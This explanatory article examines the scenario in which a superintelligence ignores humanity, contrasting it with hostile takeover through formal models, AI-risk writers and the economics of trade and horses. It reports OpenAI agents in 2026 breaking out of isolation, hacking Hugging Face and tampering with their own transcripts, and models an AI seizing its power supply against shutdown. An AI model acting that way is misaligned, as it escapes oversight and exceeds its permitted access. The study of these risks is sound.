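# Human irrelevance to a superintelligence, and how it differs from hostile takeover

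## The claim and where it came from

Human irrelevance to a superintelligence is one of several outcomes that writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have imagined. In this scenario, machine intelligence improves quickly, passes human intelligence by a wide margin, and then takes no account of people in choosing what to do. It does not work for them, and it does not fight them for control as it would in a hostile takeover. The usual comparison is with a person crossing a field, who has no plans, good or bad, for the ants in it.

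The scenario has no settled name. Writers call it indifference, obsolescence or disempowerment, but these terms mean different things. Indifference means the machine has no preference about what happens to people, obsolescence means human work no longer has value, and disempowerment means people no longer make the decisions. A machine could be indifferent to people but still depend on them for its electricity, so their work would still have value.

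### The basic concepts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. It would outdo the best physicists at physics as well as the best politicians at politics. A chess engine is not a superintelligence, although no human can beat it, because it can only play chess.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence that happens because AI systems design better AI systems. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes a chain in which one system creates a second that is better at AI research and so creates a still better third. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set the end point at systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole", which is much harder than surpassing any one person. The irrelevance scenario requires something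 like that level of ability, since a machine that was only cleverer than each individual would still have to contend with eight billion people acting together.

Misaligned AI is AI whose goals go against what its developers intended. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example from July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had set roughly 1,200 of its AI agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. It is debatable whether the agents had goals in any deep sense, but their actions were plainly outside what OpenAI had asked for.

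The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary, enormously intelligent system that cares only about how many paperclips exist. Becoming more intelligent would not lead it to care about anything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a short version of the thesis to the economist Bryan Caplan and asked him which part he denied. Caplan (2016) replied that he agreed AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to be sure about. His concession covers most of what the irrelevance scenario takes from the thesis, which is that intelligence alone would not make a machine care about people.

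Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means are useful for very different final goals. A machine for proving theorems and a machine for making paperclips would both do better with more computers and electricity, and worse if someone switched them off. In the same exchange with Caplan, Yudkowsky used this claim to argue that an AI could hurt people without hating them.

Orthogonality makes it easy to picture a mind with no interest in people, but it is harder to picture that mind leaving alone the land, energy and matter that people live on, because of instrumental convergence. The early writers on the subject mostly gave more weight to instrumental convergence.

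### Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Hawking

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

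Good was hopeful about this, or at least thought the alternative worse. His opening sentence says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People still have a role in this picture, as the machine's masters. In his famous passage, Good does not argue that the machine would be indifferent to people, and he addresses what it would want only through the word "docile".

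Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a NASA symposium. The paper predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023, and that "the human era" would end shortly after. Vinge compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. He also wrote that Good had not followed his own idea to its most disturbing consequence, which was that a machine of that kind would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This is close to irrelevance, because rabbits have very little influence on what people do. But the end of the human era would not have to mean extinction, and Vinge left the outcome open, asking whether anyone could guide events so that humanity survived.

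The best-known statement of machine indifference comes from Yudkowsky's chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," wrote Yudkowsky (2008), adding that people are made of atoms it can use for something else. The line follows a scenario in which an AI has acquired molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and can rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. It would not need robot armies or blackmail. The rearrangement would kill everyone unless the AI specifically took its effects on living things into account. Yudkowsky also compared such a process to natural selection, which is neither friendly nor hostile but does not leave anyone alone.

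The most familiar image for this idea comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered questions from the public on Reddit in 2015. He said the danger from AI lies in competence rather than malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project would flood an anthill in the valley without hating ants, and Hawking asked that humanity not put itself in the ants' position. People debating Vinge's singularity online had already suggested that humans might be like ants to later intelligences, but they were asking whether a lesser mind could still predict anything about a greater one.

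Yudkowsky and Hawking both argued that a superintelligence could be dangerous because it was indifferent to humans. In Hawking's example, the ants drown because the engineer doesn't care about them. An engineer who did care might have moved the anthill or built somewhere else. The idea that a machine far above humanity would ignore people and leave them unharmed depends on a further assumption, which neither man made, that the machine's activities won't affect the places where people live. Hawking's ants, likewise, would be safe only as long as nobody wanted to flood their valley.

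### Self-improvement in late 2026

Good's first step, machines that speed up the design of machines, was once speculation, but companies now measure it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that in March 2026 AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development while people supervised it only in broad terms, and that by August the share was 26%. OpenAI published newer numbers on 18 November. Its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial...* (2026).

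These are the developers' own measurements, and OpenAI warned that part of the gain may reflect a change in which tasks its researchers hand over. The gains are also uneven, with agents finishing 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code for inference systems, which run a finished model. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who handle the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited every idea they named to people. As long as that holds, the loop cannot run without people.

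There are few outside checks. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the study, redacted what METR called the most useful evidence, and was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate, though none of this shows that it is wrong.

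A speed-up is not yet an explosion, and Good's "unquestionably" turns out to be the weak word in his argument. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in human staff or computing power. They write *A* for algorithmic efficiency (the less computing a given level of ability requires, the higher *A* is), *C* for the capabilities of AI systems, and *Ȧ* for the rate at which *A* improves. An elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by one percent. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if

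ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1.

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors it has been well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. The second term is the loop Good had in mind, in which better algorithms make more capable AI, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Even if a machine can design its successor, the sum can still be less than 1. Each round then brings less improvement than the one before, and the process gradually dies out.

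Using the limited public data available, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if a one-unit rise in model capability, on an index maintained by the research group Epoch AI, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents arrived is 9%. By that estimate, the loop does not sustain itself at present, though they find that the return has been rising. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and in a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Wen's survey of the technical literature, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), reaches a compatible conclusion: systems can retain useful self-modifications and sometimes improve the way they produce the next ones, but experiments have not established reliably accelerating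 self-improvement.

Chan and colleagues are more alarmed. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They too say that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it, though they cite Cunningham's team for this, so it is not an independent finding. They add an estimate of what would follow once AI did all the research. The estimate depends on the return to research effort, *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, and historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

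That condition is far from certain. Experiments need computing power, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of it would stop the acceleration. Training runs can take three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how much waiting for them would slow progress. Ord focuses on this delay and shows that capability cannot grow towards infinity in a finite time unless the time needed for each cycle of the loop shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without that, so his result weakens the case for the most extreme forecasts but still allows for alarming ones.

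Ord also notes that many of the recent models track efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a given stock of computers can supply. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. This gap matters for human irrelevance because millions of tireless researchers, each about as able as a good human one, would change the world very quickly but would not be as far above people as people are above ants. Ord treats the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, since those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

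Chan and colleagues list "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" as an extreme possible result of losing control over networks of AI systems that act against human interests. GovAI, summarizing *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, warns of superintelligent systems that escape control and "act to marginalize humanity". In this version, people are marginalized because AI systems actively push them aside.

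## What it means to stop mattering to a superintelligence

An AI that pushes people aside must have some reason to deal with them, but Yudkowsky and Hawking both argued that the reason need not be hatred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests looking instead at which actions improve an AI's chances of completing its task. People then affect its choices wherever they affect those chances. Saying that an AI "wants" or "cares about" something is shorthand for saying that its objective ranks that thing higher.

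### Four ways of mattering

People could affect an AI's choices in four ways. The AI might value them, so that their welfare is one of its goals. They might be useful to it, as workers, suppliers or a source of knowledge. They might be a threat, able to switch it off or build a rival. Or they might be in its way, or have or be made of something it can use.

Writers on AI risk don't usually divide the subject this way, but the parts are familiar. Nate Soares mentions all of them in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which explains why an AI with no concern for people would destroy humanity. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) suggests that a sentient superintelligence might judge humanity by its intrinsic moral worth, instrumental utility, aesthetic appeal and historical significance. All but utility are reasons for valuing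 people. Van Belle discusses threats and resources separately, in an appendix on what such an AI might do to us.

Irrelevance is a much stronger condition than indifference, though the word "indifference" is often used for both. An indifferent AI simply does not value people, whereas people are irrelevant to an AI only if they don't matter to it in any of the four ways. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, attributes the risks of AI to indifference, as Hawking did, and illustrates this with what humans do to other animals. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to exterminate it. Builders hardly hesitate to destroy an anthill for a new motorway. Nobody in these examples bears the animals any ill will, but only the ants are irrelevant, since pig farmers spend their working day on the pigs and the hunters went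 looking for minks.

An indifferent AI could still take a close interest in people. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, systems that are merely indifferent to their operators' goals can have incentives to "manipulate, exploit, or compete with" them. A system has reason to manipulate its operators only if they can still help or hinder it, to exploit them only if they are useful to it, and to compete with them only if they have something it could use.

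### Indifference and irrelevance defined

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Suppose that an AI ranks outcomes with a utility function *U*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Split every outcome into *h*, how people fare, and *w*, everything else. The AI is indifferent to people if

*U*(*w*, *h*) = *U*(*w*, *h′*) for every *w*, *h* and *h′*.

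In words, a change in how people fare, with everything else held fixed, never changes the score.

Irrelevance concerns the AI's choice of action. Let *x* stand for anything that people might realistically do or undergo, including where they are and what they have, and let *EU*(*a* | *x*) be the expected utility of plan *a* when *x* is the case. People are irrelevant if there is one plan *b* such that

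*EU*(*b* | *x*) ≥ *EU*(*a* | *x*) for every plan *a* and every *x*.

The AI's best plan is then the same whether people go on strike, emigrate or fall ill. The word "realistically" matters because almost anything would be relevant to an AI if people could do anything imaginable.

People can remain relevant to an AI that is indifferent to their welfare, because its best plan may depend on what they will do. Suppose an AI values only the number of paperclips it makes. It can start production at once and make 1,000, or it can first seize control of its power supply, which takes time and leaves it with 900. If people are going to leave the power on, starting at once is better. If they are going to cut it before production begins, starting at once yields nothing and seizing the supply still yields 900.

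The AI can have reason to seize the power supply even if it isn't sure that humans will interfere. If *p* is the probability of a power cut, starting at once is worth 1,000 × (1 − *p*) paperclips, so seizing the supply is the better plan whenever *p* is above 10%. If seizing it reduced output by only one paperclip, the threshold would fall to 0.1%. Even a very weak humanity can therefore remain relevant to an AI if precautions use few of its resources, as most would for a superintelligence.

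*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a more everyday case. A recommendation system chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. Its objective doesn't include the user's opinions, but the posts affect those opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks on. The system therefore has an "instrumental control incentive" over the opinions, meaning that it can raise its score by changing them. Designers could remove this incentive by instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The posts might still change the user's opinions, but only as a side effect, which this definition doesn't count as an incentive.

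Everitt and colleagues also define a response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy responds to changes in some variable. They note that designers may want an AI to have a response incentive for its shutdown button. People who are irrelevant to an AI have no such button, or have one that no longer works.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, apply the same notion of indifference to places. They divide the universe into regions and call an agent indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there directly affects its utility. The regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources. Suppose that some series of actions in a region returns at least the resources it uses, as building solar panels does, and that the resources gained let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy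 exploits the region, even though the agent is indifferent to it.

In their toy model, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of cells, and each cell is 0, 1 or X, where X means disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X, or spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its score is the number of 1s, with some regions weighted more heavily. If one region has a weight of zero and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's cells or all but one. A burnt 1 yields the same energy as a burnt 0, so the pattern in the region makes no difference. If people lived there, the agent would treat them as fuel, like any other ordered matter.

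The theorems are limited to an agent that optimises perfectly and is not part of the world it acts on, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* disputes how much such results establish about real AI. But a single example, such as the paperclip case, is enough to establish the logical point.

People can also be irrelevant to an AI's choices without the AI being indifferent to them, though only in odd cases. For example, a probe a thousand light years away might aim to promote human welfare but have no means of affecting it. If an AI can affect people and values them, they are relevant to its choices.

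### Ants, cattle, horses and reserves

By these definitions, an anthill under a new road is irrelevant to the engineers. They choose the route by the slope of the ground and the price of land, and would choose the same one if the nest were empty. The ants die because their nest is in the road's path. If the nest were so large that the engineers had to plan for digging it out first, it would be an obstacle.

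A creature can be entirely irrelevant to a powerful agent and still die from what the agent does. This is by-product death, in which an activity kills someone without being aimed at killing anyone. An indifferent agent will neither persecute the creature nor show it mercy. The engineers valued the land under the anthill whether or not ants lived on it, and a formal test of whether the ants affect the plan does not show that the plan can kill them.

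Cattle, by contrast, are relevant because they are useful. A rancher may feel nothing for them but still has to plan around their feed, diseases and price. Soares suggests that people haven't broken cows down for spare parts mainly because nobody can yet reassemble the parts into something more useful, and that cultured meat may reduce the number of cattle as the car reduced the number of horses. He adds that the remaining horses are there because some people like having them around. Horses went from being useful to being valued, without ever becoming irrelevant to everyone.

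People keep land as a wildlife reserve, despite its other uses, because they value what lives there. They put up fences, pay rangers and change their plans if a species declines. So the animals matter to people, even though visitors mostly leave them alone. Van Belle argues that if even selfish humanity can set aside vast tracts of land for conservation, a superintelligence is unlikely to see people as a threat to the resources it needs. The comparison gives some reason to hope that an AI would value people a little, but no reason to think it would spare people it did not value, since people build roads on land that they do not value for its wildlife.

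### The sidelining argument

Writers mostly leave the argument for human irrelevance implicit. Spelled out, it has six premises:

1. The AI is far more capable than all of humanity together.
2. It has no preference about what happens to people.
3. People can do nothing for it that it could not get more cheaply in another way.
4. People cannot endanger it or its plans, either directly or through anything they might build.
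5. Nothing that people own or live on is worth the trouble of taking, and nothing else the AI does ruins it.
6. The AI spends no attention on people.

Therefore the AI neither attacks people nor helps them.

The resource premise (5) distinguishes an AI that leaves people alone from one that kills them as a by-product. Without it, the conclusion still holds as worded but is not reassuring. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the example of a superintelligence that covers the planet with data centres and energy infrastructure. This would kill people without being an attack on them. To avoid killing them, the AI would have to notice them and care what happened to them, and premises 2 and 6 rule out both.

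The resource premise is deliberately worded broadly. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers an AI that does not try to take anything people have but pursues its goals in ways that greatly harm them. Waste heat or a poisoned atmosphere could do as much harm as theft. The paper suggests that people might pay such an AI to stop, if they could set and enforce the terms cheaply enough. That may be so, but an AI that would accept payment still has a use for people, so the proposal depends on rejecting premise 3.

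Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show mathematically what happens when human interests and an AI's goal compete for the same resources. In their example, people care about four features of an online platform: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The features share limited attention and screen space, so the squares of their levels can add up to at most 100. If each feature stood at 5, the levels would total 20. An optimiser that counted only revenue and engagement quality would raise those two to about 7.1 each and let the others fall to zero, for a total of about 14.

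Their first theorem generalises this. If the process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the objective ends at its minimum. The proof is that if a missing feature were any higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in the objective. The missing features fall only because they draw on the same limited resources, not because the objective penalises them. If human well-being used up nothing that served the AI's goal, the optimiser would have no reason to reduce it. The resource premise is that, across the whole planet, human well-being does use up things that would serve that goal.

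A wide capability gap (premise 1) makes it more likely that people are useless and harmless to the AI, which supports premises 3 and 4. But it also makes taking things easier, which undermines premise 5. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that their agent trades with people only while trade yields more than force, and that this is reasonable to expect only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

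Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the same point about competence in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary scoring rule for its camera images would do everything it could to get high-scoring images, and might make the world look nothing like the present one in the process. But the proof assumes that optimising an objective unrelated to human preferences typically leaves people with almost nothing they value. Someone who expects the AI to do its work far from Earth would reject that assumption.

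Eden adds that the wider the intelligence gap, the more indifferent a superintelligence may be towards people. If indifference means having no preference about what happens to people, this is hard to reconcile with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Conservationists, for example, are far more intelligent than the animals they protect. Eden's claim is more plausible if it is about irrelevance, since a wider gap leaves people with less to offer and fewer ways to interfere.

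*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) sets out an argument that an AI able to dominate humanity would have good reason to do so, because it could then pursue its goals without interference. The less people could interfere, the weaker this reason would be, and if they could do nothing to obstruct the AI, disempowering them would gain it nothing. But Soares points out that a humanity that had just built one superintelligence could, if left unchecked, build another, which might be a serious rival. Premise 4 therefore has to cover future machines as well as people with access to a power switch, which makes it much harder to defend.

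The attention premise (6) may seem to follow from the others, since attention paid to something irrelevant is wasted. For Everitt and colleagues, a variable has value of information if the agent could do better by knowing it before deciding. Facts about irrelevant people have no such value. But an AI can also ignore people just because it hasn't looked. In one of their examples, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades, and applicants' race affects which schools they attend and so their results. If the system has no data on race or schooling, its predictions don't respond to race, but it would use race if it had the data. In the same way, an AI might not notice people who are relevant to it, and they could begin to affect its decisions once it looked.

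An AI that leaves Earth and works elsewhere comes closest to satisfying all six premises, but distance alone would not keep people safe. Soares observes that an AI that enclosed the sun to capture its energy would freeze the biosphere without touching it, so the AI would have to leave enough sunlight for Earth or go to another star. The people who built it could also build another AI after it left. If it wrecked their chip factories to prevent this, they would have mattered to it as a threat, and they would have to live with the damage. People would be both irrelevant and unharmed only if the AI left Earth enough sunlight and saw no need for precautions. Van Belle's table of seven possible futures, which draws on the physicist Max Tegmark, ranges from a shared utopia through a zoo to human extinction, but does not include an AI that simply leaves.

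## Would humans still be useful?

The usefulness premise (3) is that a superintelligence could get anything people can do for it in another way, with fewer resources. A basic result in economics seems to contradict this. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, so a superintelligence might gain from trading with people even if it could outperform them at every task.

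### Comparative advantage

Economists call this result the law of comparative advantage and credit it to David Ricardo. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
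| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania. Without trade, it spends 18 hours making 30 hotdogs and 8 hours making 30 buns. With trade, it spends 16 hours making 60 buns and 9 hours making 15 hotdogs, then swaps 30 of the buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. It ends up with the same amount of food after 25 hours instead of 26. Sylvania makes only hotdogs and saves five hours.

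Both countries gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hotdog. In the time Freedonia needs to make one hotdog, it could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. If Freedonia trades two buns for each hotdog, it gives up fewer buns than it would by making the hotdog itself, and Sylvania gets more buns than it could have made in the same time. The same trade would still benefit both countries if Sylvania's workers took a hundred times as long to make everything.

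But Ricardo's law compares trade with no trade, and a much stronger country can also take what it wants. Suppose that with Sylvania's land Freedonia could make ten hotdogs in five hours instead of six. Its 30 hotdogs would take 15 hours and its buns 8, for a total of 23. Taking the land would save three hours, compared with one from trade. Yudkowsky makes this point about the Americas, where the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land Native Americans lived on. Europeans traded with them for furs, deerskins and other goods, but still took most of their land.

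The general condition is simple if taking the weaker party's resources would end the trade. Let *T* be what the stronger party gains from trade, *R* what the weaker party's resources would be worth to it, and *F* the full cost of seizing them, including any trouble that follows. Trade protects the weaker party only if

*T* > *R* − *F*.

In the example, *T* is one hour and *R* is three, so Sylvania is safe only if conquest would take Freedonia more than two hours. A wider capability gap would probably shrink *T* and *F*, and new technology would raise *R* by giving a superintelligence more uses for land and energy. If it could take the land and still force people to work, even a large *T* would not protect their freedom.

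People would also have to earn enough to live on. Yudkowsky notes that the arithmetic of comparative advantage rests on the assumption that everyone's labour continues to exist, whatever it costs to keep the workers alive. They would face competition too. He says that to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77, Arnault must both value it at more than $77 and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky's main subject is sunlight, and he thinks it would be odd if people could turn a given amount of it into more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could.

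### Trading with ants

A common objection to the idea that advanced AI might trade with humanity is that people don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in response that ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue to a crack in a wall. People can't force ants to do this work, and can take only dirt and a few crumbs from them.

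Grace makes a rough estimate of what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants takes perhaps three weeks to strip the carcass of a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the cafeteria floor weigh less than that. The ants could therefore keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour.

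In Grace's view, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay for it. Ants may also lack the concepts to understand a deal and the memory to keep one. If people could tell ants that leaving a house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, the ants could have the honey and avoid being killed, and the house would be free of ants. AI systems can talk to people, so they would not face this obstacle.

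The honey deal would be fragile, though. The householder gives the ants honey because they are a nuisance, and only while honey is cheaper than poison. The ants matter as an obstacle, so they would get nothing if they lived harmlessly at the bottom of the garden.

Grace accepts that the comparison with ants also fails in a way that is worse for people. Ants can do many things that humans can't, but AI may eventually be able to do everything that people can. She adds that AI might become very powerful before then, so people might keep some niche uses for a while. That seems likely at least at first, since AI runs on chips and power stations that people build and repair. But an AI with its own goals would have reason to end its dependence on people.

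An AI could also build better workers. Ants have an advantage in small spaces only because engineers can't yet make ant-sized robots that do the same jobs as cheaply. A superintelligence that needed workers with hands would not have to use humans. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not stay useful, because an AI could get more out of their matter and energy by rearranging them into something more efficient. This is a claim about *R* as well as *T*, since even if people were good workers, machines made from the same resources might be better.

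Another objection to Grace is that humans use animals they can communicate with, and mostly don't bargain with them. A sheepdog understands commands and rewards, but the shepherd decides what it eats, and breeders have selected dogs over many generations for wanting to obey. Grace's defenders can answer that a biscuit for good behaviour is already a simple trade, and that owners would make more such trades if they could explain themselves better. Someone whose dog eats deer droppings would gladly give it treats to stop, and save on vet's bills. Better communication does make a creature more useful, but it doesn't give the creature any say over the terms. A superintelligence that could redesign people might find that cheaper than paying them to work.

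### What happened to horses

The closest precedent is probably the horse. In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that technology might do to workers what it had done to horses. Most economists now dismiss the comparison because the mass unemployment he feared never came. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* takes it more seriously, and begins with the long period when people wrongly predicted the end of the working horse.

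Overall demand for horses held up when England built canals, even though a horse on a canal could pull about 50 times as much cargo as a horse on a road. Cheaper transport greatly increased the amount of cargo. Railways did destroy some horses' jobs, and the number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

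The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually replace horses in nearly every job. The change was slow at first. A 1915 tractor sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light work, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. According to RethinkX's *What do you mean by this time we are the horses?* (2026), the US horse population peaked at well over twenty million in the mid-1910s and was down to around three million by 1960. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* similarly reports that the population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960.

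Comparative advantage did not save horses, and the essay uses a simplified farm to explain why. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Suppose the farmer has one of each and three acres to plough. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can plough the other two and still haul 30 ton-miles. Without the horse, the tractor ploughs all three and has time to haul only 20. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, and if hauling that extra freight earns less than the horse's daily keep, the farmer does better without the horse.

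Mechanisation also made horses cheaper to feed. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the discussion below the essay, the author suggests that other costs, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, did not fall in the same way. AI might lower people's cost of living much more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse, so it isn't obvious that human wages would fall below subsistence.

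The author uses a small model in which output comes either from people using equipment or from robots alone. Investors buy whichever earns more, so better robots draw investment away from the equipment that makes people productive. If equipment accounts for a third of the value of what people produce, wages fall unless people's tools improve at least a third as fast as robots. If robots improved by 10% a year, people's tools would have to improve by about 3.3%. The author takes the existing trend to be 1–2% a year, and at that rate wages would keep falling until human labour was obsolete.

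In 1940, 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms, but federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 19,000, partly because many farmers were attached to their old animals and kept them. Most horses that still have jobs, in racing or pony rides, have them because the customer wants a horse. Soares points out that people keep the remaining horses because they like them. He and Yudkowsky conclude that humanity would have to stay useful to a superintelligence or have it care about people in particular.

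Some jobs are valued partly because a human does them. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that a computer could hardly replace athletes, because much of sport's value comes from human struggle and achievement. Jobs of this kind might survive for as long as people had money to spend on them. But that demand comes from humans, and a machine with no preference about people would have no reason to pay for such work.

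Unlike horses, people own land, houses and shares, and might be able to live on those even if nobody needed their work.

### An economy that does not need labour

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means knowing how to do every kind of human work with computers, given enough computing power. He distinguishes this from superintelligence, and there is no machine in his model with goals of its own. For each kind of work, the amount done is

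*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power assigned to the job, and *α* is the computing power needed to match one unit of human labour. If a job is impossible for computers, *α* is infinite. Restrepo assumes that *α* eventually becomes finite for every job and that total computing power grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy must have more of, or pay ever higher prices for, to keep growing. It might include producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work, which might include crafts and hospitality, is valuable but does not hold back growth. He proves that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them.

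Suppose people and computers specialised, as comparative advantage might suggest, so that only people grew food and computers did everything else. The supply of food would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and food would become so expensive that it made sense to use computers to grow it too. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck.

Wages do not fall to zero in the model, because computing power always has other uses, and workers earn what the computing power they save could have produced. People doing supplementary work earn less than it would cost to automate them, since otherwise computers would take over. Wages therefore have a ceiling while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. On those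 figures, eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. That is very far off, since he puts the total for today's computers at 10²¹, equivalent to a thousand such brains.

If half of all workers stopped today, Restrepo writes, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed". The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading his paper as formalizing the case for trading with ants, in which a far more capable party leaves some small jobs to others because it has better things to do. Restrepo's model supports a weak version of that case. People can be slightly useful forever, so the usefulness premise could be false as stated. But a gain from trade that is tiny compared with the rest of the economy is a very small *T*, and would protect people only if their land and energy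 were worth even less to the AI or were hard to take.

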